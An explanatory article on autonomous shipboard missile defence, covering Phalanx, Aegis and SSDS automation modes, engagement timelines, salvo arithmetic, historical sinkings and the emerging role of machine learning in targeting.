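# Autonomous missile defence at sea and the move to unmanned warships

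## Why do warships let a machine decide when to fire?

Autonomous missile defence at sea means shipboard guns, missiles and decoys that can detect an incoming weapon, select it as a target and fire on it without waiting for a person. Navies have relied on such systems since about 1980, and most large warships now carry at least one. Until recently, a crew on board always switched the system on, watched it work and could stop it. Navies are now sending unmanned surface ships to sea and intend to arm some of them. The effect of leaving the crew ashore depends on what the crew did on board, which in the last seconds of a missile attack is less than one might think.

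### The missile and the layers against it

Anti-ship missiles are guided missiles, and many fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until late in their flight. A training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, divides anti-ship missiles into subsonic ones, which fly at about nine tenths of the speed of sound, and supersonic ones, which fly at more than twice the speed of sound. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) counted roughly 100 variants in service, in development or being designed. Some weave or dive as they approach, and some carry jammers.

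Ships defend themselves in layers. Farthest out, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles attack whatever carries the anti-ship missiles. Roe, in *The NATO Seasparrow Surface Missile System*, repeats the old principle of killing the archer and not the arrow. Some anti-ship missiles are launched anyway. Roe puts the ship's self-defence zone between about 20 nautical miles (37 km) and a mile or so from the hull. Short-range missiles such as Seasparrow, which several NATO navies developed together, work in that zone.

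The close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range gun or missile mount, is the ship's final defence. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) lists gun, missile and hybrid types, and says that designers built them to respond faster than a person can. The most common is Phalanx, an American 20 mm gun with its own radar.

A ship can destroy a missile ("hard kill") or mislead it ("soft kill"). Jamming confuses the missile's seeker, and decoys give it a false target. Hard kill and soft kill can interfere with each other, and Ousborne discusses how to coordinate them in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*. Defences also vary by ship. In the US fleet that Bath (2020) describes, cruisers and destroyers use the Aegis combat system, while another group of ships uses the simpler Ship Self-Defense System, which links short-range missiles and Phalanx guns.

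### One step in the loop

Every layer of the defence follows the same engagement loop: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, check the result, and start again if the missile is still coming. In Roe's account of Seasparrow, a person does little of this.

A search radar passes a target's position, sometimes only a rough bearing, to a second radar, which turns, finds the target and tracks it. The computer works out how long an interceptor (the defending missile) would need to reach the target, and alerts the operator once it is within range. The launcher turns towards the predicted meeting point. The interceptor tests itself, tunes to the ship's radar and reports ready. After launch, the radar lights up the target so that the interceptor can home on the reflection, while a radar operator watches and listens to the returning signal to judge whether the shot worked. The firing officer then orders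 a second salvo or releases the launcher.

Seasparrow's two modes differ only in what triggers firing. In semi-automatic mode the firing officer gives the command, while in automatic mode the system fires as soon as the target is within reach.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has a term for each setting of this switch. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may find and rank targets, time the shot and steer the interceptor, as long as the operator chooses the target. A specific group could be one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft, so a weapon ordered to shoot at anything resembling a given missile is not semi-autonomous.

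An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive classes some of these systems as operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a malfunction. A weapon can meet this definition even if the operator has too few seconds to step in.

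People in the field more often talk about where the human stands relative to the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches this vocabulary to the directive's:

- **In the loop** (semi-autonomous): the weapon waits for a person. Seasparrow in semi-automatic mode is an example.
- **On the loop** (operator-supervised): the weapon acts, and a person watches and can stop it. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives Aegis as the naval case. Its automatic mode exists for raids too large for human operators, and the crew can quickly take back control.
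- **Out of the loop** (autonomous without supervision): nobody can intervene after launch. Work's example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which flew to where a ship ought to be and, if it found nothing, began a radar search of the area. The US Navy never fired it in combat and has since retired it.

The definitions don't quite match, because the research service equates "autonomous" with "out of the loop", while the directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Under the directive, Aegis in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Work gives a purer example of a weapon with the human out of the loop: CAPTOR, a moored mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. However, the directive does not apply to mines.

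### How many seconds are there?

A radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a bit further than a straight line would, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. Some geometry then gives the distance *d*, in kilometres, at which an antenna at height *a* first sees a missile at height *m*, both in metres:

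*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*)

For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in 31. A taller mast adds little time because the horizon distance depends on the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling the height to 40 m adds under 8 km, or about eight and a half seconds against the faster missile. Detection at the horizon is also a best case. Ousborne points out that clutter near a coast and a small radar reflection can both delay detection until well after the missile has crossed the horizon.

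Not all of this time is available for deciding whether to fire. The radar must first turn a few echoes into a firm track, which took several seconds on the ships Ousborne described in 1993 (he expected upgrades to bring this below one second). The interceptor also needs time to fly. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman work through an example in which a missile is detected at 56 km and both it and the interceptor fly at Mach 1. The missile covers only about 3.5 km during a 10-second reaction time, but the two then close on each other for 76 seconds and meet 26 km from the ship, half the remaining distance. The intercept must also not happen too close to the ship, because debris can still strike it.

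The table subtracts these items for the 28 km case. It assumes four seconds to form a track, an interceptor averaging 600 m/s and no intercept closer than 2 km. The last row also allows for a second shot, with three seconds to see whether the first one worked. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular ship.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
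| From horizon to impact | 92.1 | 30.7 |
| Last 2 km, too close to intercept | −6.7 | −2.2 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 2 km | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Forming a track | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| **Left for a decision, one shot** | **78.1** | **21.2** |
| **Left for a decision, keeping a second shot in hand** | **68.6** | **5.3** |

Prengaman and colleagues put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds. A crew facing one subsonic missile therefore has time to look, confer and shoot twice. Against the supersonic missile, a person can authorise only one shot, because the decision uses up the time needed for a second. Three shots in sequence are impossible however quickly the decision is made, because the first interceptor would have to launch while the missile was still some 55 km away and far below the horizon.

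Their own example leaves less time. They assume an effective horizon of 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile covering half a nautical mile per second, which gives 20 seconds from first sight to impact. After the same subtractions, about 10 seconds remain, which is too short for a 15-second decision. They conclude that a ship cannot use a "man-in-the-loop" process in this case, and the US Navy therefore made an automatic mode a top-level requirement for the system they were building.

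I would apply this argument only to fast, low missiles that the ship first detects at its own horizon. A slow drone leaves the crew minutes to respond, and a warning from an aircraft or another ship's radar also gives them more time. Against a single subsonic missile, automatic fire is convenient and guards against inattention, but a navy could reasonably decide to do without it.

When an attack is fast, automation lets the crew decide how to respond before it begins. Ousborne thought operators could no longer react to the threat as it happened, so he wanted them to manage their weapons through rules set beforehand. Naval engineers call such a rule a doctrine statement. The crew uses it to specify in advance which tracks the system should engage and how.

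A ship that fires automatically will occasionally fire when it shouldn't, with little or no time for anyone to prevent it. Prengaman and colleagues say no design can rule this out, so they limit how often it may happen. They allow one false alert to the operators every 24 hours and one false recommendation to fire every *x* hours, where *x* is classified. The limit is ten times stricter for automatic gunfire than for a recommendation, and a hundred times stricter for an automatic missile launch. Officers who expect a hard attack can choose a more sensitive setting, which lets the system fire on weaker evidence.

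### Four missiles at once

A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defence can engage in the time available. Even in a smaller attack, the numbers are unfavourable to the defence.

Suppose a ship's short-range missiles stop 80% of incoming missiles and its guns independently stop half of the rest. Each incoming missile then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of getting through. If four missiles attack, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 34%. With eight missiles, the chance of at least one hit is about 57%.

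Prengaman and colleagues write the same calculation as *P*<sub>RA</sub> = (*P*<sub>def</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>. Here *P*<sub>RA</sub> is the "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that none of *N* missiles hits, and *P*<sub>def</sub> is the chance of defeating each one. The US Navy judges ship defence by this all-or-nothing measure because a single hit can do so much damage. To score well, a ship must defeat each missile with a probability of around 99.5%, and no single weapon is that good. Ships therefore layer their defences. Three engagements at 80% each would defeat 99.2% of missiles, and a ship attacked by four missiles would escape unhurt about 97% of the time.

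So far every missile has had to pass both layers, but true saturation begins when some face only one. A Seasparrow battery has one or two radars for guiding its interceptors. Suppose it has two, and four missiles arrive so close together that each radar can guide interceptors against only one. Two missiles then face both layers and two face only the guns. The chance of at least one hit rises from 34% to 80% (1 − 0.9² × 0.5²), although every weapon is as accurate as before. Missile makers understood this early. Ousborne cites French and Swedish firms that advertised near-simultaneous arrival, which their missiles achieved by adjusting thrust or flying through preset waypoints.

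Slow decisions have the same effect as missing radars. An operator who approves targets one at a time, at 15 seconds each, needs a minute to approve four, but a supersonic salvo arrives in 30 seconds.

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, built a general model of such exchanges. Older models treated a sea battle as a steady mutual wearing down by gunfire. Missiles come in bursts, as Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, explains, and Hughes modelled the bursts. In its basic form:

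ships put out of action = (missiles that would hit − missiles the defenders stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

*Punching Combats Equations* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991), by Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares, describes the idea in much the same terms. Its main lesson is that a salvo scores hits only when it has more missiles than the ship can stop. A ship that can stop three missiles takes no hits from a salvo of three, but three hits from a salvo of six. Stopping one more missile in the same half-minute can therefore matter a great deal, and faster decisions are one way to do it.

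The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that the two layers fail independently. If both rely on the same radar track, anything that corrupts the track impairs both. In the extreme case, the guns miss every missile that the interceptors missed, so each missile gets through 20% of the time and the chance of at least one hit from four missiles rises from 34% to 59%.

The missiles' results can also be linked to each other. If each of four missiles still has a 10% chance of hitting, but all four succeed or fail together, the chance of any hit falls to 10%, though the ship then takes all four. Armstrong later checked the random version of Hughes's model against simulations of 486 scenarios and found that it generally performed well, but less so where the missiles' results were positively correlated. Prengaman and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of sensor and weapon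 so that one jammer, or one patch of weather that interferes with radar, does not defeat them all at once.

### Eilat and Sheffield

On 21 October 1967, long before warships had an automatic firing mode, two Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built Styx missiles thirteen miles off Port Said. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, counts four missiles, while NavWeaps counts three. The second wave struck about an hour after the first, during the rescue. According to HistoryCentral, 47 of the crew died and 100 were injured.

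The sinking of *Eilat* alarmed navies everywhere, but its lessons were open to dispute because the ship dated from the Second World War and had weak anti-aircraft guns and no electronic defences. Jammers and decoys seemed to be a large part of the answer, and most warships soon had them. *Phalanx* (2021), from the naval history site Naval Gazing, describes the next steps, which were a first, fairly crude ship-launched version of the Sparrow air-to-air missile and a contract for a last-ditch gun. The US Navy wanted the gun quickly, so it chose an existing 20 mm weapon, which became Phalanx.

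Some of this work was already under way before the loss of *Eilat*. Roe dates the requirements for Seasparrow to 1966 and says the sinking gave the programme "further impetus". Lockheed Martin's *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet* also links the sinking to the programme that became Aegis, but the company makes the system and has reasons to favour a dramatic account of its origin.

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the British task force. One hit HMS *Sheffield*, a modern destroyer, and the ship was lost. Twenty people died and 26 were injured. The Exocet is subsonic, so by the arithmetic above the crew should have had about a minute to react, but they did not use it. The Guardian's 2017 report on the declassified inquiry, preserved by News Sniffer, describes an absent air-warfare officer, a blanked radar and a warning that nobody acted on.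 In the inquiry's view, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*, quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack.

The independence assumption leaves out shared failures like this one, which happened near the start of the engagement loop, where every later layer depended on it. An automatic gun with its own radar would not have needed the missing officer, though somebody would still have had to switch it on. British ships had no such gun. The Royal Navy moved fast afterwards. On 17 November 1982 a defence minister told Parliament that the carrier HMS *Illustrious* had Phalanx and that HMS *Invincible* would get it shortly (Hansard, 1982).

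The change went beyond individual guns. In November 1986 the US Secretary of Defense invited NATO allies to work together on ship self-defence, and their studies proposed a short-range missile that would fire under automated rules. The Ship Self-Defense System grew out of that work. In 1997 the US Navy evaluated it at sea on a crewed ship, using only subsonic target missiles to protect the crew. The testers used a special test ship for supersonic targets. Prengaman and colleagues report that the system defended that ship in fully automatic mode with nobody on board.

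## How does a ship's defence system pick a target and shoot on its own?

The American Phalanx system combines a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled gun on one mount. It draws power and cooling water from the ship but can find, select and shoot a target without any other sensor or weapon. The Aegis combat system spreads these functions across an entire ship. Engineers built in most of the criteria Phalanx uses to identify a target, whereas the crew of an Aegis ship writes many of its rules before sailing.

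### One Phalanx engagement

Suppose a missile flying at 300 m/s has got past the ship's other defences. Phalanx's search radar scans continuously and filters out echoes from stationary objects such as land. According to NavWeaps, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands during sea trials in 1977, despite heavy jamming.

The computer estimates the range, speed and heading of whatever remains and uses them to judge whether it is a threat. To count as one, an object must be approaching at a speed typical of a missile or an attacking aircraft, on a path that leads to the ship or needs only a small turn to reach it. The exact thresholds are secret. Phalanx relies on its own measurements for this test and does not query an aircraft's transponder, so it can class a friendly aircraft that flies like a missile as a threat. The version that entered service in 1988 ranks the first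 six threats at about 9,100 m, when the missile is 30 seconds away.

The tracking radar then locks onto the top-ranked threat and measures its position and speed much more precisely. According to General Dynamics' data sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), the system draws 18 kW while searching and 70 kW while tracking. The mount turns at up to 115 degrees per second, so it needs a little under two seconds to swing from one side of the ship to the other, which is a serious delay if two missiles arrive together from opposite directions.

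The Phalanx gun opens fire at about 3,600 m, although NavWeaps puts its maximum effective range at only 1,490 m. It probably starts early in part because it corrects its aim while firing. Its radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts the gun to bring the two together. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls this "closed-loop". It lets the gun correct for effects that nobody measured beforehand, such as a crosswind or a slightly misaligned barrel.

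A correction takes effect only when the new rounds reach the missile. Rounds leave the gun at 1,113 m/s. If they kept that speed, the first would reach the 300 m/s missile about 2,800 m from the ship, and rounds fired after a correction would reach it at about 2,200 m, so the missile would face corrected fire throughout the gun's effective range. A missile flying at 900 m/s would meet the first rounds at about 2,000 m and the corrected ones at 1,100 m, after crossing a quarter of that range. Because air slows the rounds, they would actually meet either missile closer to the ship.

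The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, and 3,000 against boats and other small threats. At the higher rate, 75 rounds a second, the 1,550-round magazine lasts about 21 seconds. Firing at one subsonic missile from 3,600 m until impact would use about 900 rounds, so the system has to detect quickly when it has succeeded. Its computer tracks the target and stops firing when the target is no longer on a threatening path. The first version fired continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. The 1988 version matches burst length to the type of target, which leaves more rounds for the next one. Two people can reload the gun in under five minutes, but most raids are over by then.

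Phalanx also has to be in working order. NavWeaps cites US Navy records from the late 1990s showing that the guns were available only 72% to 81% of the time.

### What the crew sets on Phalanx

The US Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes two main modes for Phalanx. In automatic mode, the computer runs everything from search to kill assessment. In manual mode, it still finds the target and classifies it as a threat, but then displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator to shoot. The computer therefore still largely determines what counts as a target, and an operator with ten seconds and no other information has little basis for disagreeing.

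The crew makes its more considered choices earlier, when it decides whether to load and arm the gun, which mode to use, which sectors the gun may fire into and what counts as threatening. Some limits on the sectors are physical. The mount turns about 150 degrees to either side, so it cannot cover about 60 degrees behind it, and every ship needs cut-outs to stop its guns hitting its own masts and decks. A crew may want further restrictions when its helicopter is landing or a friendly ship is close by. The US Navy does not publish the settings its ships use.

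An operator can control Phalanx from a panel near the gun or from another in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights. From either panel, the operator can use a manual override to break off an engagement. The override is most useful before the gun opens fire, because the gun can fire 150 rounds in the two seconds an operator might take to notice a mistake and react.

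On some ships, an upgrade described by FAS lets the combat system control the gun's mode and rules. The crew then writes rules for the whole ship instead of setting up each gun separately.

### Aegis and its four settings

The US Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983, on the cruiser *Ticonderoga*. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), written for a US Navy laboratory that develops Aegis, describes two of the system's computers. One, called Command and Decision, combines reports from several sensors into a single track for each object. The other, the Weapon Control System, calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet its target.

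*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy commander, lists the information a rule can use, including the track's position, height, course and speed, how close it will come to the ship, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. A rule can also use the identity assigned to the track and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, in which the ship sends a coded radio question and the aircraft's transponder answers. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence, because enemy jets, missiles and friendly aircraft with broken transponders all fail to reply.

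Doctrine statements are if-then rules that determine how the system acts on this information, and each can use a different degree of automation. In Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the US Navy's Aegis training centre, explains and demonstrates the four automation settings.

In Manual mode, people work through the engagement step by step. Galluch's team took well under a minute from receiving a simulated track to launching a missile. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, which more than halved the time, but a person still decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but, despite its name, also waits for a person to act. Only Auto-Special fires by itself at any track that meets its conditions. In the demonstration, the missiles launched within a few seconds.

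A ship can use several settings at once. Its captain might activate Auto SM against aircraft, which usually give the crew some time to think, and Auto-Special against cruise missiles. Officers and senior enlisted specialists begin drafting the doctrine statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons they expect to meet, and the captain approves them. They prepare a cautious set for normal conditions and another set that the crew can activate with one button in a saturation attack. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless written orders delegate this to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight during a watch.

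The system also has a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. Nothing can fire unless someone inserts a key into the switch and turns it to green. With the key at red, the weapons get no firing voltage, whatever the software commands. When crews reach a new area, they switch on the radar and the doctrine but leave the key at red, to see whether the system would have fired on any ordinary traffic.

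Auto-Special's legal category can depend on how the crew uses the key. In Galluch's demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red with Auto-Special switched on, turned it to green after the target appeared, and turned it back once the missile had gone. In effect, a person authorised each shot. Montgomery concludes that this practice makes Aegis a semi-autonomous weapon rather than a supervised autonomous one. That seems right for a single target. During a raid, though, the crew would have to leave the key at green. The computer would then choose among the arriving tracks without a person authorising each shot, and the same ship and software would be a supervised autonomous weapon.

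Galluch's crew could also stop an engagement after launch. In a final demonstration, they let Auto-Special fire, then pushed a button that destroyed the simulated interceptor in flight. A crew cannot recall Phalanx rounds after firing them.

Naval officers disagree about how often captains should use Auto-Special. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had tested it and could switch it on in seconds. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but he worried about a watch of ten or twelve people having to control fighters, fight off small boats and launch a helicopter while cruise missiles came in from several directions.

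Montgomery thinks this leaves ships exposed. Her study opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The crew has the key turned off and gets less than five seconds of warning before supersonic missiles hit. The scenario is harsh, but it shows a weakness in Galluch's position. His team's manual shot would come too late against a supersonic missile first seen at the horizon. Being able to switch on the doctrine in seconds helps only if the captain has those seconds and recognises the attack. The case for keeping doctrine off therefore depends on warning from intelligence or other ships, as well as on the crew's speed.

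### One rule and three aircraft

Real doctrine statements are secret, but a plausible one might read as follows:

*If an object in the air is within 30 km, below 300 m and faster than 200 m/s, will pass within 2 km of the ship, gives no valid transponder reply, and nobody has marked it as friendly or neutral, engage it in Auto-Special.*

The table applies this invented rule to a sea-skimming missile, an airliner at cruising height and a friendly jet returning to a nearby carrier with a failed transponder. All three are 25 km away, and nobody has yet marked any of them.

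| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Below 300 m | Yes (5 m) | No (10,000 m) | Yes (150 m) |
| Faster than 200 m/s | Yes (300 m/s) | Yes (240 m/s) | Yes (250 m/s) |
| Passing within 2 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No valid reply | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Result** | **Fire** | **Hold** | **Fire** |

Even if the airliner's transponder failed, its height would still protect it. Soon after take-off an airliner is below 300 m, but it is then flying at less than half the speed the rule requires. It could meet every condition only by flying very low and very fast, which pilots avoid anyway. A well-written rule can therefore protect civilians, and Scharre argues that a system following one should not have fired on the airliner that the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988.

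The friendly jet meets every condition, because its height and speed differ from the missile's but are still within the rule's limits. Raising the minimum speed to 270 m/s would exclude the jet, but also any slower cruise missile. The officers could instead exempt a corridor through which friendly aircraft return, but the system would then not fire automatically at an enemy missile that approached along it. They could use Auto SM, in which a person looks at each track, but this adds seconds of delay. Or a member of the crew could mark the jet as friendly, using its flight plan, a radio call or its position report over a datalink. This would not weaken the defence, but somebody has to do it in time, which is harder in the kind of fight for which the crew switched on Auto-Special.

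Rules can also interact. Suppose a second statement assigns any unidentified aircraft above 300 m to Auto SM. If a friendly jet that the ship has not identified descends from 400 m to 200 m, the system no longer needs a person's approval to fire at it. The pilot has done nothing unusual, and an officer reading either statement alone would find no fault with it.

Montgomery interviewed several operators who lacked confidence in Aegis's automatic fire, partly because they did not fully understand how the statements interact and partly because coasts and unsettled air can make a radar miss real objects or show false ones. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped to develop these systems, had already written in *Next Generation Combat Systems* (Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues, 2005) that it is "not a trivial exercise" for a crew to work out what the system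 will do if left alone.

Testing the doctrine with the key at red catches some of these surprises, but it only shows how the rules treat the traffic nearby at the time. Scharre points out that peacetime traffic is a poor guide to a battle. To learn how the rules would treat the jet with the dead transponder, a crew has to think of that case and simulate it.

### How sure must the computer be?

The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which US carriers and amphibious ships use in place of Aegis, can either display "recommend engage" as advice or fire missiles, jam and launch decoys by itself. FAS's *MK-1 Ship Self Defense System [SSDS]* distinguishes two kinds of doctrine statement, one for identifying tracks and one for engaging them. Both assume that the track is real, and the system's designers have published unusual detail on how to determine that.

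Radars pick up waves, birds and stray signals, so a typical surveillance system waits for about four matching echoes in seven sweeps before it starts a track, which is too slow for a supersonic missile. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes a shortcut that uses the Doppler effect, the shift in an echo's frequency when the object is moving. The shift gives the object's approach speed, and a single echo from something close and fast is enough to start a track.

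Starting a track does not yet permit automatic fire. The designers wanted false engagements to be "many, many years" apart, so SSDS gives each track a quality score. The score is the logarithm of the expected number of hours between false tracks of that kind. A score of 2 means one false track every 100 hours, and a score of 5 means one every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Each new echo that appears where the computer predicted raises the score. How much it raises it depends on the probability that a random echo would have landed there anyway:

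*P*<sub>fa</sub> = 1 − (1 − *A*/*G*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *A* is the size of the window where the computer expects the next echo, *G* is the size of the whole region, and *N* is the number of echoes in that region per sweep.

In an invented example, the window covers a thousandth of the region and each sweep picks up 50 random echoes, so the probability that at least one lands in the window is 4.9%. A matching echo then makes it about 20 times less likely that the track is false and adds 1.3 to the score. A track that starts at 2 needs three matching echoes to pass 5. With 500 random echoes, as near a busy coast, the probability rises to 39% and each match adds only 0.4, so the track needs eight. Clutter therefore delays firing even when no person is involved, and a captain who wants fewer false shots must accept a longer delay.

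According to the same article, SSDS smooths each track in more than one way. It assigns weapons using a version that responds slowly, so that assignments do not jump between targets with every new echo. A faster version points the Seasparrow radar, which has to keep its beam on a missile that may be weaving.

### What other navies' systems can do alone

The US Navy and General Dynamics both call Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon system (CIWS) that performs every step, from search to kill assessment, by itself. This seems to conflict with the Dutch Goalkeeper, which also has its own search and tracking radars and can go from detection to firing without human action. The claim may depend on a narrow definition of kill assessment, and it appears in a sales document.

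Most other systems split the work between the mount and the ship. In the table, "the whole loop" means every step from detecting a target to firing at it and moving on to the next.

| System | Weapon | Where the sensors are | What can run automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Airframe Missile (US and Germany) | 21 short-range missiles | On the ship | Launch, if the ship's combat system permits it, and homing |
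| SeaRAM (US and Germany) | 11 of the same missiles | On the mount, adapted from Phalanx | The whole loop |
| SSDS (US) | The ship's missiles, guns, jammers and decoys | On the ship, and on other ships through a network | The whole loop |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | 30 mm gun | On the mount | The whole loop |
| AK-630 (Russia) | 30 mm gun | Separate fire-control radar, which can serve two guns | Tracking, aiming and firing at an assigned target |
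| Kashtan (Russia) | Two 30 mm guns and eight missiles | Tracking on the mount, search on a separate command module | The whole loop, with missiles first and guns for whatever gets through |
| Type 730 (China) | Seven-barrelled 30 mm gun | Tracking on the mount, search on the ship | Tracking, aiming and firing at an assigned target |
| Type 1130 (China) | Eleven-barrelled 30 mm gun | As for Type 730 | As for Type 730, at a higher rate of fire |
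| C-Dome (Israel) | Tamir interceptors, as in Iron Dome | The ship's main radar | Predicting where a threat will land, choosing which ones to engage and guiding the interceptor |

Where the table lists a gun as firing at an "assigned" target, either a person or the ship's combat computer can assign it, so it is hard to tell from the gun's name how much the crew does. An AK-630 on a ship with an automated combat system may be as autonomous as a Phalanx, while the same gun on an old patrol boat may need a sailor to point it. Russia and China publish much less than the United States about how their crews use the automatic modes, and Israel has not said how often a C-Dome crew leaves the launch to the computer.

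SeaRAM shows that an automatic loop can easily be adapted to a new weapon. It uses Phalanx's radars and electronics but replaces the gun with a missile launcher. The missile reaches several times as far as the gun, and it homes on the target's heat and radar emissions, so the mount does not have to guide it. SeaRAM can therefore fire at a second target while the first missile is still in the air, which a single gun cannot do.

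The number of states counted as owning such weapons depends on which systems are included. NavWeaps reported about 900 Phalanx guns in 22 navies in early 2007. In their 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. Their figure includes land-based systems as well as ships, so it is an upper bound for navies. It also predates the rush to buy defences against drones. More recent writing often gives no number. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says only that the United States "and other states" have fielded autonomous functions for decades.

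### Fixed rules and machine learning

Nearly everything described so far runs on fixed rules. Phalanx compares measurements with thresholds, Aegis works through if-then statements, and SSDS calculates probabilities from a formula. Whether this counts as artificial intelligence depends on the definition. Montgomery defines AI broadly, as any non-biological ability to accomplish complex goals, and so concludes that the US military has used it since the 1980s. Machine learning is a narrower category, in which software derives its own criteria from examples that engineers supply.

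For a long time the US Navy's engineers planned to improve automation by adding rules. Schmid and colleagues compared their proposed "decision automation" to Aegis doctrine and wanted a richer language for writing rules, a wider range of information and more kinds of action. More recent accounts describe machine learning at a different stage of the process. Watermolen reports that it now speeds up Aegis's radar processing by filtering out noise, and calls this especially valuable against cheap drones, whose slow, unpredictable flight fits poorly into rules written for missiles. Operators still select the weapon, according to the same article. The article gives no detection or error rates, so it doesn't show how well the machine learning works.

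Other navies have tried AI at later stages of the loop. In May 2021, the Royal Navy tested two AI programs on warships during a live missile-defence exercise off Scotland. Startle monitored the air picture and alerted the operator to threats, while Sycoiese ranked the threats and suggested the best weapon against each. The crew still decided whether to fire.

Assigning weapons to targets is a good task for a computer because the obvious choice can be badly wrong. Suppose a ship has one interceptor and one gun against two missiles, A and B. The interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping A and a 70% chance of stopping B, while the gun has a 50% chance against A and only 10% against B. If the ship fires the interceptor at A, the target it is most likely to hit, the gun must take B, and the ship stops both missiles only 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1). Firing the gun at A and the interceptor at B stops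 both 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7).

This small problem needs no learning, since a computer can check every combination. Eight interceptors against eight missiles allow about 17 million assignments, which is still manageable. The number grows very quickly for a group of ships with dozens of weapons, where each choice also affects what remains for the next wave. A learned method could help by finding good assignments quickly without checking them all. It would also be relatively safe to try, because ordinary software can score a suggested assignment and reject a poor one.

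Learned identification is harder to check than a doctrine statement, which a reviewer can read to work out how it would treat a jet with a broken transponder. Engineers have to judge a trained classifier mainly by its results on test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier would cause a false engagement less than once in ten years of operation, a navy would need about 30 years of representative data without an error, by a standard statistical rule. Many ships recording at once could collect this fairly soon, and simulation could add more, but neither source would include much of the confusion of a real battle.

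An enemy can also search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Scharre describes experiments in which researchers evolved meaningless patterns that image-recognition networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Those were older networks, and they classified pictures, not radar echoes. The method still matters for ship defence because an opponent can develop such inputs in advance on a copy of the classifier or a similar model, then use them at sea.

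Fixed rules have some of these problems too. A large enough set of them becomes hard to understand, as the Aegis operators told Montgomery, and an enemy who learns a threshold can stay just below it. The two approaches also interact within a single ship. If a learned filter reports a flock of birds as a fast, low track, a doctrine statement in Auto-Special will treat that track like any other. A program meant only to clean up the radar picture can then cause a launch, even though no one gave it authority over a weapon.

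## How well have these systems stopped missiles and drones?

There have been no public reports of an enemy missile hitting an American warship since 1987, apart from Iranian claims that US commanders deny. That period includes 15 months off Yemen in which, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*, the US Navy fired more air defence missiles than in the previous 30 years.

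This is weaker evidence for automatic fire than it appears. Navies seldom say which weapon stopped a missile, and hardly ever say whether a person or a computer fired that weapon. Trials do record such details, but nobody can safely fire a salvo of supersonic missiles at a crewed ship to test its defences. In two of the best-known cases in which missiles hit ships, the crew had not set the automatic defence to fire.

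### What the trials have covered

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges weapons independently of the services that buy them. For Aegis, it long lacked the means to measure the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that a ship survives a whole attack undamaged. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 2014, attributes this to the Navy's lack of an adequate simulation of the Aegis combat system and of a test ship equipped with Aegis.

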